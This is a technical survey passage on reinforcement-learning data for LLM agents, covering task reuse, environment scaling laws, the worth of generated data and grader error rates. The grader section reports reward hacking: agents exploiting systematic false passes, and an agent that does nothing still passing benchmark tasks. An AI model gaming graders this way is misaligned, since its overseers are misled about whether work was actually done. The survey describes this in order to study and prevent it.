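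Success rates also rose, though by much less than a factor of 1,600. On 100 held-out tasks, ECHO reached 63.7% with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 54.9% for GRPO. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised the rate from 2.70% to 5.17% for that model and from 5.17% to 10.79% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The number of successes was small. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the smaller model went from 12 to 23 and the larger from 23 to 48. The results are also sensitive to the balance between the two goals. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave prediction four times its normal weight, some agents drifted into useless commands whose output was easy to predict.

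*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results from ECHO on the same benchmark, starting from models that had already imitated 50,000 recorded attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 5.9% with ECHO and 5.6% with GRPO, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% with ECHO and 12.3% with GRPO. Shrivastava and colleagues also found almost no gain on this benchmark with a model that had first imitated an expert. Its score went from 7.64% to 7.87%.

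Zhang and colleagues got better results from prediction when they moved it to the imitation stage and then used ordinary GRPO. The smaller model's success rate rose from 5.6% to 7.2%. The larger model's success rate on a single attempt fell from 12.3% to 11.0%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 23.6% to 27.0%. *EnvRL* also reports gains from learning how the environment responds, from 72.8% to 77.4% on ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.0% on WebShop. These results suggest that the warning about invented output is too broad, although success rates do not measure how often an agent makes things up where no test would catch it.

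Predicting output could also make some environments useful before anyone has written a grader for them. In some of the ECHO experiments, a model improved on unfamiliar tasks by acting in the environment and learning to predict its output, without any scores.

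## How far a fixed set of tasks can be reused

In reinforcement learning, a model can practise the same mathematics problems about 25 times and do almost as well as if every problem had been new, whereas text in pretraining starts to lose value after about four readings. Reuse in agent training usually ends because the agent learns to solve more and more of the tasks on every attempt, and it learns nothing further from those tasks.

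### Repeated text in pretraining

An epoch is one run through a whole dataset. The usual rule in pretraining is that up to four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that each further epoch adds less. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trace the rule to 2023 work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who also proposed a formula for how much new text a repeated dataset is worth:

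effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated from training runs. When R is small, a repeated token counts almost as much as a new one. As R grows, the effective amount of data approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*).

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) estimated R* from models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs. The estimate was 7.75 with the usual weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, and 13.97 with weight decay ten times as strong.

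| Epochs | Worth in new text, usual weight decay | Worth in new text, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 × U | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 7.6 × U | 10.2 × U |
| Ceiling | 8.75 × U | 14.97 × U |

The formula has a flaw, which is that effective data never fall, while real models eventually get worse. Lovelace and colleagues therefore replaced the ceiling with a penalty:

prediction error = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

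The first three terms are the error that no model can avoid, the error from having too few parameters (N) and the error from having too little data. In these terms, a repeated token counts as much as a new one. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which grows with every epoch and is largest for a big model on a small dataset. At the usual weight decay, this formula explained 95% of the variation among runs with repeated data, compared with 58% for the older formula. With the fitted constants, a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million tokens does best after about eight epochs. Strong weight decay reduces P by about 70%, so the model can train for more epochs before reaching its best result.

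The spacing between repeats also matters. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on 800 million tokens of mathematics, mixed with web text. Accuracy on mathematics peaked after about 30 epochs when each epoch included 50 million tokens of web text, and after about 175 when each included 800 million. An amount in between gave the highest peak. They suggest that repeating a text becomes useful again once the model has started to forget it. The model was very small by current standards, and they call the results preliminary.

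### Repeated tasks in reinforcement learning

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of reuse in reinforcement learning. The researchers fixed the total number of problems used in training, counting repeats, and varied how many were different. With a total of 50,000, for example, a model could be trained on 50,000 problems once each, 2,000 problems 25 times each or 500 problems 100 times each. Each smaller set kept the same mix of easy and hard problems.

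Tan and colleagues found that error on unseen problems stayed about the same when they repeated the training problems up to 25 times, but the model clearly overfitted at 100 repeats. They concluded that the total number of updates matters more than the number of different problems. They studied models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters but don't specify in the text which size they used for the reuse test. All the training problems were mathematical, and the skills hardly carried over to code or science.

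This result comes from replacing new problems with repeated ones within a fixed total, so it doesn't show that adding more epochs will keep improving a model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 epochs on MATH, a set of competition problems. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new ones stayed at about 72%. The later epochs mostly made the model's solutions less varied.

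Repeating tasks in reinforcement learning is probably less harmful than repeating text in pretraining, because only the task stays the same. Repeating a web page in pretraining gives the model the same words in the same order, so it can reduce its error by memorizing them. An agent that attempts the leap-year bug again produces new rollouts, in which it may try commands it didn't try before, and the algorithm compares these new attempts with each other. The algorithm also never trains the model to reproduce the bug report or the developer's fix. An agent can still memorize an answer it has found, especially if the answer is a single number.

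Repetition sometimes helps with fixed examples too, so new attempts can't be the whole explanation. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate worked solutions. Training on 400 solutions for 128 epochs beat training on 51,200 solutions once by 12 to 26 percentage points. Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. It finished only 24% of them after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs.

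There is less evidence on reuse for agents, and it is less favourable. *CodeMidas* (2026) trained coding agents on sets of about 1,000, 3,000 and 5,500 tasks with the same settings, and the larger sets gave better results. This fits He and colleagues' finding that extra rollouts on tasks already in the training set bring the smallest gains.

Some of the harm from repetition may also come from faulty training software. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on the same 160 tasks for 230 epochs, or 1,150 attempts per task. Two public training recipes reached a success rate of about 70% and then became unstable. One problem was that the software around the agent repaired badly formatted commands, and training then rewarded the agent for writing them. After Liu and colleagues fixed this and several other faults, the success rate reached 95.8% and stayed there.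 This rate was measured on the practised tasks, so it shows that long repetition need not make training unstable, but not that the agent kept improving on other tasks.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, took reuse to its limit by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on one problem per run. A problem about the pressure of wind on a sail worked well even though its recorded answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of 12.7). The one-problem result in the table comes from a different problem, and the two-problem result comes from training on both.

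| Training problems | Accuracy on MATH500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

In the run on the sail problem, the model made 1,024 attempts before each round of updates. Within 100 rounds it was solving the problem nearly every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising long afterward. Overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 rounds, or 1.4 million attempts. By then its reasoning on the sail problem had become multilingual gibberish with the right calculation mixed in, while its answers to test questions were still readable and mostly correct.

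One problem can't contain the mathematics needed for 500 others, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. Wang and colleagues found that a large part of the improvement came from fixing the format of answers, both with one problem and with the full set. When they trained the model only to vary its output more, without scoring its answers, accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 37.6-point gain from the single problem in the table.

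*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on a single problem can also help in subjects far from mathematics. Like the experiment that trained only 13 numbers, this result is much weaker evidence about agents that have to learn unfamiliar software.

### When a task stops giving a signal

GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group of rollouts. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n contains both results is

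1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. With 8 rollouts it is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A group of 64 rollouts takes eight times as much compute as a group of 8. If a task's pass rate stays at 2%, eight epochs with 8 rollouts each give the same 73% chance of at least one success as a single group of 64. Hard tasks are therefore worth repeating. Repeating tasks with a 98% pass rate mostly produces more successes that the algorithm can't learn from.

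As a model improves, tasks that were hard for it become easy. In *EP-GRPO* (2026), a model made 8 attempts at each MATH problem, and the share of these groups that gave no learning signal rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that a model eventually solved about 75% of its 12,000 problems on every attempt, which left about 3,000 useful ones.

A fixed set of tasks can also become less useful as an agent trains on it. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent for three epochs on 2,699 tasks, with 8 rollouts per task. They repeated the experiment with different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it reads. With one harness, the share of groups without a signal rose from 44.7% to 51.4%. With another, it stayed at about 43% because the number of tasks the agent always solved grew more slowly. Three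 epochs are too few to tell how quickly a task set becomes less useful in general.

A model can also receive a training signal from a problem without making much progress on it. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 hard problems on which a model improved slowly. On 22% of them, the model received at least as many useful updates as on an average learnable problem. More rollouts alone would probably not have fixed the slow progress on those problems.

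### Choosing and retiring tasks

Developers choose tasks to suit the current model. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that no rollout solves may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become solvable later. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%.

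At a 70% success rate, however, 94% of groups of 8 attempts still contain both successes and failures, and a score carries 0.88 bits by the entropy formula. Dropping the task makes sense if a harder one is ready to replace it, but a developer with few tasks has good reason to keep it longer.

Screening can remove most of a collection. Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidate tasks, of which 21,681 ran and could be graded reliably, and kept the 2,699 that a model solved one to three times in four attempts. In the unscreened collection, the model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%. Training on 951 screened tasks improved an agent, but training on 951 tasks drawn at random from the unscreened collection produced no improvement. By this measure, the useful supply can be less than a tenth of the tasks available.

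Screening also has to continue during training. Dynamic sampling draws more tasks than it needs and discards those that give no training signal, but only after running their rollouts. *LiteResearcher* (2026) instead tests the whole set before each stage of training and keeps the tasks that the agent solves in one to seven of eight attempts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that these results go out of date between stages, and trains a separate estimator to predict a task's difficulty before any rollouts. These methods waste less compute, but they don't add tasks.

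A model may also need to revisit retired tasks. Liu and colleagues retired a coding task once all eight rollouts solved it, which had removed 44% of their 7,500 tasks by update 350. On a sample of the retired tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model had a 95% success rate at update 350, so most of the tasks had been properly learned, but its success rate fell to 85% by update 500. A 9-billion-parameter model stayed at 97%. The smaller model may have lacked the capacity to retain old skills while learning new ones. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) deals with this kind of loss by returning to mastered problems from time to time.

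Revisiting old tasks can preserve a skill, but further progress requires enough new tasks, and they must get harder as the agent improves. A small starting set can work almost as well as a larger one if new tasks are continually made from it. *SWE-growth* (2026) began with 101, 400 or 1,000 coding tasks and used a model to insert new bugs in each round. The trained agents solved 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, so ten times as many starting tasks added only 1.3 points. Matching the difficulty of new tasks to the agent's ability is harder. *ClawLoop* (2026) generated 1,024 candidate tasks in each round and had to discard between 34% and 54% of them because the agent solved them either every time or never.

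## Which kind of agent data runs short first

New environments, such as repositories, websites and applications, probably run short first. Training on more of them helps an agent do better in unfamiliar ones, and training on more variants of a few helps less. Tasks probably come next. AI models can write them cheaply, but an agent learns little from extra tasks that all share a few environments. Rollouts run short last because a developer can always generate more with more compute, though each doubling improves the agent only a little. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and some results in the most detailed study conflict with each other.

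### Three quantities varied separately

In that study, He and colleagues count distinct environments, distinct tasks after removing near-duplicates, and the average number of rollouts for each pairing of a task with an environment. Two environments are distinct only if they differ in their tools, the form of their state, the effects of actions or the way the grader works, so a new bug in the same repository is a new task but not a new environment. One task can fit many environments. Mathematics problems, for example, could run on an average of 41 versions of a Python tool server.

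They measure results with a quantity that plays the part of prediction error in pretraining:

L = −ln(success rate)

A success rate of 30% gives an L of 1.20, 50% gives 0.69 and 90% gives 0.11. For a model with 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B) that solves mathematics problems with Python, the fitted law is

L = L∞ + a × E^(−0.41) + b × T^(−0.26) + c × R^(−0.11)

E is the number of environments, T the number of tasks and R the number of rollouts per environment-task pair. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and a, b and c are constants. A small extra term accounts for how environments and tasks affect each other.

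He and colleagues estimated each exponent by varying one quantity and fixing the other two, at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 rollouts. They tested 8 to 256 environments, 320 to 10,240 tasks and 1 to 32 rollouts, with three training runs at each point. Every run in the environment series used the same tasks, about 2 million rollouts and 1,000 updates, so the larger sets' better results didn't come from extra training. The agent practised in each environment 32,000 times when there were 8 and 1,000 times when there were 256.

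| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in its own term from doubling it | Exponents for other models and kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 17% | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Rollouts | 0.11 | 7% | 0.09 to 0.13 |

An exponent of 0.41 means that each doubling gives a cut of about 25%, since 2^(−0.41) is about 0.75. Adding rollouts also added compute. In a fairer comparison that held compute fixed, rollouts looked even weaker, and their exponent fell to 0.07.

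The order was the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, for two other model families, for GRPO and PPO, and for coding, web, app and search agents. He et al. claim only that this order holds and expect the values to change with the model and the setting.

### Predicted and measured gains

The percentages in the table apply to only one term of L, so the effect on the success rate is much smaller. With the published constant for environments, 3.39, the environment term is about 0.35 at 256 environments. Doubling the number of environments lowers the term by 0.09, which multiplies the success rate by 1.09, so a rate of 31.2% should rise to about 34.0%.

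He and colleagues measured this step and got 31.5%. The measurement came from a trial they ran on the same model and the same kind of work to choose what value to fix each quantity at. The table compares the trial's results with the law's predictions for an eightfold increase from the lowest value tried.

| Increase | Success rate before | Predicted by the law | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 512 environments | 28.1% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
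| 2,560 to 20,480 tasks | 27.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| 2 to 16 rollouts | 25.4% | 27.3% | 31.0% |

Environments helped much less than the law predicts, while tasks and rollouts helped more. Eight times as many environments added 3.4 percentage points, and eight times as many tasks added almost the same, 3.3. The paper also lists slopes between neighbouring points, calculated without a fitted curve. These imply a success rate of about 47% at 256 environments, but the trial measured 31.2%. These results are hard to reconcile, so the ranking of environments and tasks is less certain than the narrow margins of error suggest.

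### New worlds and new structure

The case for new worlds is stronger because it doesn't depend on the fitted law. The exponent of 0.41 doesn't measure the effect of new worlds, since all the environments in the mathematics experiment came from one world, the Python tool server. They differed only in structure, such as whether variables persisted from one command to the next or whether the server cut off output after 200 characters.

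In a separate experiment, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 and changed how many worlds they came from. The setups ranged from 64 variants of a single repository to 8 variants of each of 8 repositories. The number of tasks, rollouts and the compute stayed the same.

| Worlds × variants of each | Coding | Apps | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
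| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | not tested |

The coding and app tests used repositories and apps the agent had not trained on. Success on the coding tests rose by almost half without more environments, tasks or compute. The website results are weaker evidence because the web domain had only five sites, and the agent was tested on the same sites it trained on.

He et al. estimate an exponent of 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for structure, so doubling the number of worlds cuts the worlds term by 26%, and doubling the number of structural variants cuts the structure term by 18%. Varying the structure helps about as much as adding new tasks. Changing only an environment's content, such as its starting data, has an exponent of just 0.07. With four worlds and 16 variants of each, doubling the worlds helped about as much as tripling the variants.

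These estimates come from very few worlds, at most 11 repositories, 8 apps and 4 websites. The gains on coding also shrank with each doubling of worlds, from 4.4 points to 2.8 and then 0.9. Some of that decline must come from the experiment's design, since each doubling halved the variants. The experiment can't show whether a developer with 10,000 repositories would gain much from another 10,000.

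Extra tasks help little without enough environments. When He and colleagues varied both, adding tasks to a small set of environments brought almost no improvement. In the date library, for example, a thousand bugs would give the agent a thousand goals, but it would always search the same files, run the same tests and read the same kinds of error message. Once it knew the library well, more bugs would mostly give it practice at what it could already do.

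Microsoft has about three agent tasks per code repository but more than 800 per environment for other software tools, so this seems to matter most for tool use. If the pattern holds for larger models, Microsoft's tool-use training has much more to gain from new environments than from new tasks.

A count of environments means little unless the developer also says how they differ. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more rollouts, adding tasks under the same rules, or building worlds with new rules. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes varying the harness as well, since most training keeps it fixed while the tasks and environments change. He et al. would count some of these harness changes as changes in structure, because under their definition a different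 way of editing files makes a new environment.

### What generated data are worth

He and colleagues also estimated how much real data a set of generated data can replace:

effective data = real data + κ × generated data

They trained agents on mixtures of real and generated data, then used the fitted law to find how much real data alone would have given the same success rate. With equal amounts of each, κ was 0.71 for environments made with *Agent World Model*, so 100 real environments and 100 generated ones worked about as well as 171 real ones.

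Generated data become less valuable as their share grows. Success first rises above the level reached with real data alone, then declines. He et al. define collapse as the point where success falls 5% below that level.

| Generated data | κ with equal amounts | Generated items per real one at the peak | Generated items per real one at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
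| Tasks | 0.54 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Rollouts | 0.34 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The proposed explanation is that some kinds of data get more correction from outside the model that generates them. A generated environment is a program that has to run at every step of every rollout. A generated task only needs an answer that a grader can check, so its content and difficulty can drift away from real work. Generated rollouts mostly repeat the habits of the model that produced them. In line with this, the measured difference between generated and real data grew fastest for rollouts and slowest for environments.

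These ratios contradict the paper's premise that generation has made the supply of agent data effectively unlimited. A developer with 100 real environments would do best by adding about 240 generated ones, and would do worse with more than about 850 than with none. The useful supply of generated environments would therefore grow only in proportion to the real supply. This reading assumes that generated environments were added to a fixed number of real ones. The early rise in success suggests they were, but the paper describes the mixtures used to estimate κ as having a fixed total.

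The exact ratios are not very reliable. For tasks, the paper reports that the curve falls to 5% below the real-data level at a ratio of 3.4 but reaches that level itself at 4.0. A declining curve would reach the real-data level first. The "real" data also seem to be partly generated. The mathematics problems were synthetic, and He and colleagues got the 256 environments by removing duplicates from 2,048 generator outputs. A stronger generator than their 32-billion-parameter one might also raise the limits.

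The supply of new structures is also limited. The generator could vary four features of an environment, with 4, 4, 3 and 8 options, which allows 384 combinations. The largest training run called for 500 environments, so He and colleagues used all 384 structures and reused 116 of them in other worlds. Creating more structures would require someone to design new kinds of variation.

New worlds have no such ceiling, but He and colleagues ran out of them first. They write that the number of real worlds they could obtain, not their budget, limited the experiment.

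### Dividing a budget

In their budget rule, He and colleagues divide the price of each kind of generated data by its κ to get the cost of replacing one real item. A generated environment is priced at $4.10 and has a κ of 0.71, so replacing one real environment costs $5.77. A generated task is priced at 18 cents, and replacing one real task costs about 33 cents.

They fitted the rule to small budgets and models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then tested it on the 14-billion-parameter model with four times the largest of those budgets. The rule gave a split of 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 rollouts per pairing. It predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the measured rate was 51.3%. A split adapted from pretraining, which treats all agent data as one quantity, reached 47.3%. With about 60% of the compute, the rule's split matched the plan that put nearly everything into rollouts, hence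 the paper's claim of up to 1.7 times the efficiency.

However, the growth rates in the rule don't follow from the published derivation, which adds up the costs of environments, tasks, rollouts and model size. If a budget doubles and none of these grows by more than 27%, spending also grows by at most 27%, leaving most of the new money unspent. The formula in the appendix also implies that rollouts should grow faster than environments as budgets rise, because the environment term shrinks quickly and the rollout term becomes a larger part of the remaining error. The published rule instead has environments growing faster than rollouts. The evidence for the rule therefore comes from the training runs, in which it beat two alternatives, one of them extreme.

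Price can also change which data a developer should buy next. He and colleagues calculate that new worlds are the best purchase up to about $40 each, but they think a repository with a working test setup plausibly costs more. A developer who can't add worlds gets better value from new tasks than from new structure, because tasks help about as much and cost a twenty-third as much. In coding, tests are slow and 19% of rollouts fail for technical reasons. With those costs included, environments and tasks should grow at about the same rate under the rule.

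### Other experiments with more environments

Several other groups have found that agents and reasoning models improve with more environments, although none separates new worlds from new structure. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral, and checks the answers. The model answers in text, without tools. When it gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program adds harder ones.

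This design is a good test of whether the number of problems matters, because a single environment can produce unlimited problems. Zeng and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. They kept the training setup the same, and each larger set included the smaller ones. All four models did better with more environments, so unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting, did not make up for a lack of variety.

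They also continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while further training on the original problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. Variety accounts for only part of the larger gain, because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model and the old problems did not.

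*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the manual work with an automatic process that turned 4,973 programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments. On a fixed training budget, accuracy rose for both models tested as the number of environments grew from 8 to 64, 512 and 2,739. The paper also compares the full set with RLVE and with two fixed collections of mathematics problems. The table shows averages over five reasoning tests.

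| Training data | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| 7,500 fixed problems | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| 103,000 fixed problems | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| RLVE environments | 37.8 | 53.5 |
| SCALER's 2,739 environments | 40.2 | 54.3 |

Training on almost 14 times as many fixed problems made little difference, which fits the view that the number of tasks is a poor measure of agent data. But SCALER has nearly seven times as many environments as RLVE and scores only 2.4 points higher on the smaller model and 0.7 higher on the larger. When Xu and colleagues changed how long the system waits before dropping an environment that is too easy or too hard, the smaller model's average varied from 38.1 to 40.2, a range almost as large as its 2.4-point gain. The number of environments may therefore matter less once there are several hundred, at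 least for problems of this kind.

He et al. classify RLVE as a source of tasks, not environments, so by their definition these two experiments mostly test the effect of having more types of task. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that training on 20,000 generated problems of four types led to better results on mathematics tests than training on 25,000 real programming problems, but the two sets differed in much more than the number of types.

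*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, is closer to real agent work. Each environment combines a database built from web data with tools for reading and changing it. As the number of environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four kinds of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains beyond 500 environments.

Much of that rise may come from another part of the training, in which the model imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model. The scores at zero environments match the model's scores before any of this training, including the imitation. About half of the total gain comes from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The slower gains after 500 environments are more informative, because all the models being compared had already had some training.

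*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on 50, 75 and 85 tool-use environments. Scores rose with each increase in environments, but more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. The more useful result is that 85 environments with 2,575 tasks gave better results than other training sets with far more of both, so the quality of environments can matter as much as their number.

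## Why a task needs a reliable grader

An agent can practise in any environment, but training improves it only if the scores separate good attempts from bad ones. Random scoring errors mostly slow training down. It is much worse if the agent can learn to get passing scores for bad attempts, because training then reinforces those attempts as if they had succeeded. Reliable graders exist mainly for short tasks with checkable results, so the lack of graders explains part of the shortage of agent data.

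### False passes and false fails

A grader can fail an attempt that succeeded (a false fail) or pass one that failed (a false pass). If the hidden tests for the date library require an error message with exact wording, an agent that handles 29 February correctly but words the message differently gets a 0. If the tests cover only one leap year, an agent whose fix works only for that year gets a 1.

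Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. If errors depend only on whether the attempt really succeeded, the average reward is

average reward = F + (1 − F − N) × S

If an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts, and the grader passes 10% of the failed attempts (F) and fails 15% of the successful ones (N), the average reward is 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.30, or 0.325. This is close to the true success rate because the two errors nearly cancel out. But out of 1,000 attempts, the grader passes 255 successful ones and 70 failed ones, so 22% of the passes are wrong. The errors also shrink the average difference in reward between a successful and a failed attempt from 1 to 0.75. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes F, and learns from that smaller difference. If F and N add up to 100%, the scores contain no information about success, and if they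 add up to more, training makes the agent worse.

False passes do the most damage on hard tasks, which have few real successes to outnumber them.

| True success rate | Average reward (F = 10%, N = 15%) | Passes that are wrong | Average reward (F = 2%, N = 2%) | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.475 | 11% | 0.500 | 2% |
| 30% | 0.325 | 22% | 0.308 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.175 | 51% | 0.116 | 16% |
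| 2% | 0.115 | 85% | 0.039 | 50% |

The best graders have error rates of about 2%. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a 2% error rate for a grader that people checked on 200 cases. If an agent actually succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a task, half the passes this grader gives would be wrong. Some developers accept tasks with measured pass rates of 2% to 3%, and many of those passes could be grading errors.

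Models can learn even when many scores are wrong, if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 72.0% on MATH500 after training with the scores reversed on 40% of its mathematics questions, compared with 75.9% when all scores were correct. Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed, so the tolerance varies. False passes also seem to do a little more harm than false fails. In a coding experiment, the model scored 20.8 with no errors. With the same total error, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

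Grading errors that follow a pattern can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the task was meant to require. In one controlled experiment, the grader wrongly passed any answer with a particular feature, and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the feature earned a pass only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The harm therefore depends less on how common false passes are at the start than on whether the agent can find and repeat them. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. A bad grader also wastes the compute used to train on a task, which Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task.

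### Kinds of grader

| Grader | What it checks | Cost of a score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The final answer against a key | Almost nothing | Fails correct answers in another form |
| Unit tests | What a program does when it runs | Computing time | Fails valid alternatives, or passes incomplete work |
| Final state | The records or files the agent leaves behind | Little computing time | Fails valid alternatives, or passes an agent that did nothing |
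| Model judge with a rubric | A list of written criteria | From a fraction of a cent to several minutes of model time | Passes work that misses the criteria |
| Human expert | Anything the expert can assess | Skilled working time | Experts disagree |

A program that compares a model's answer with an answer key rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it may reject a correct one, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that such programs accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. The rate also depends heavily on settings, with four common configurations accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

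Unit tests can be too strict because their developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 tasks from a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened. A model did not solve these 138 tasks consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original fix, such as a function named `get_annotation` that the task never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The share of flawed tasks among all 500 is probably lower, since OpenAI picked tasks that its model had trouble with.

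Developers usually validate a coding task by running its tests on the original fix, which weeds out many broken tasks. As Prime Intellect points out, this can't reveal tests that wrongly reject other correct solutions, because the original fix passes its own tests by definition. Prime Intellect's *Multi-Agent Systems in PRIME-RL* describes a judge agent that explores the code and can overrule the tests. This should reduce wrongful rejections, but the judge can also pass bad work.

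Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests covered too little. A review by AI agents put that share at 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common flaw.

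Checks of the final state work best when the right result is a specific record. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that graders had failed and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, including some on impossible tasks. It found no wrong verdicts among the 24 from checks of records in business software. False fails made up 14.0% of the verdicts from checks of a desktop computer's state and 21.7% of those from one set of checks on web answers and pages. The samples are small, and the percentages are shares of fail verdicts, so they can't be used as N in the formula.

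These checks can give the wrong grade when the agent should change nothing, such as when it should refuse a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. τ-bench could also deny credit to an agent that correctly changed nothing, because it scored only conversations that ended properly. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one agent was graded in only 51% of its episodes. Grading the rest raised its accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43, and most of the gain came from tasks that required no change to the database.

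Model judges can assess results that no simple program can, but they tend to be too lenient. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge that used screenshots passed 27.9% of failed attempts on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Automatically generated checks passed 25.9%. A judge that inspected the application itself passed 13.9%, but gave no verdict in 22% of cases.

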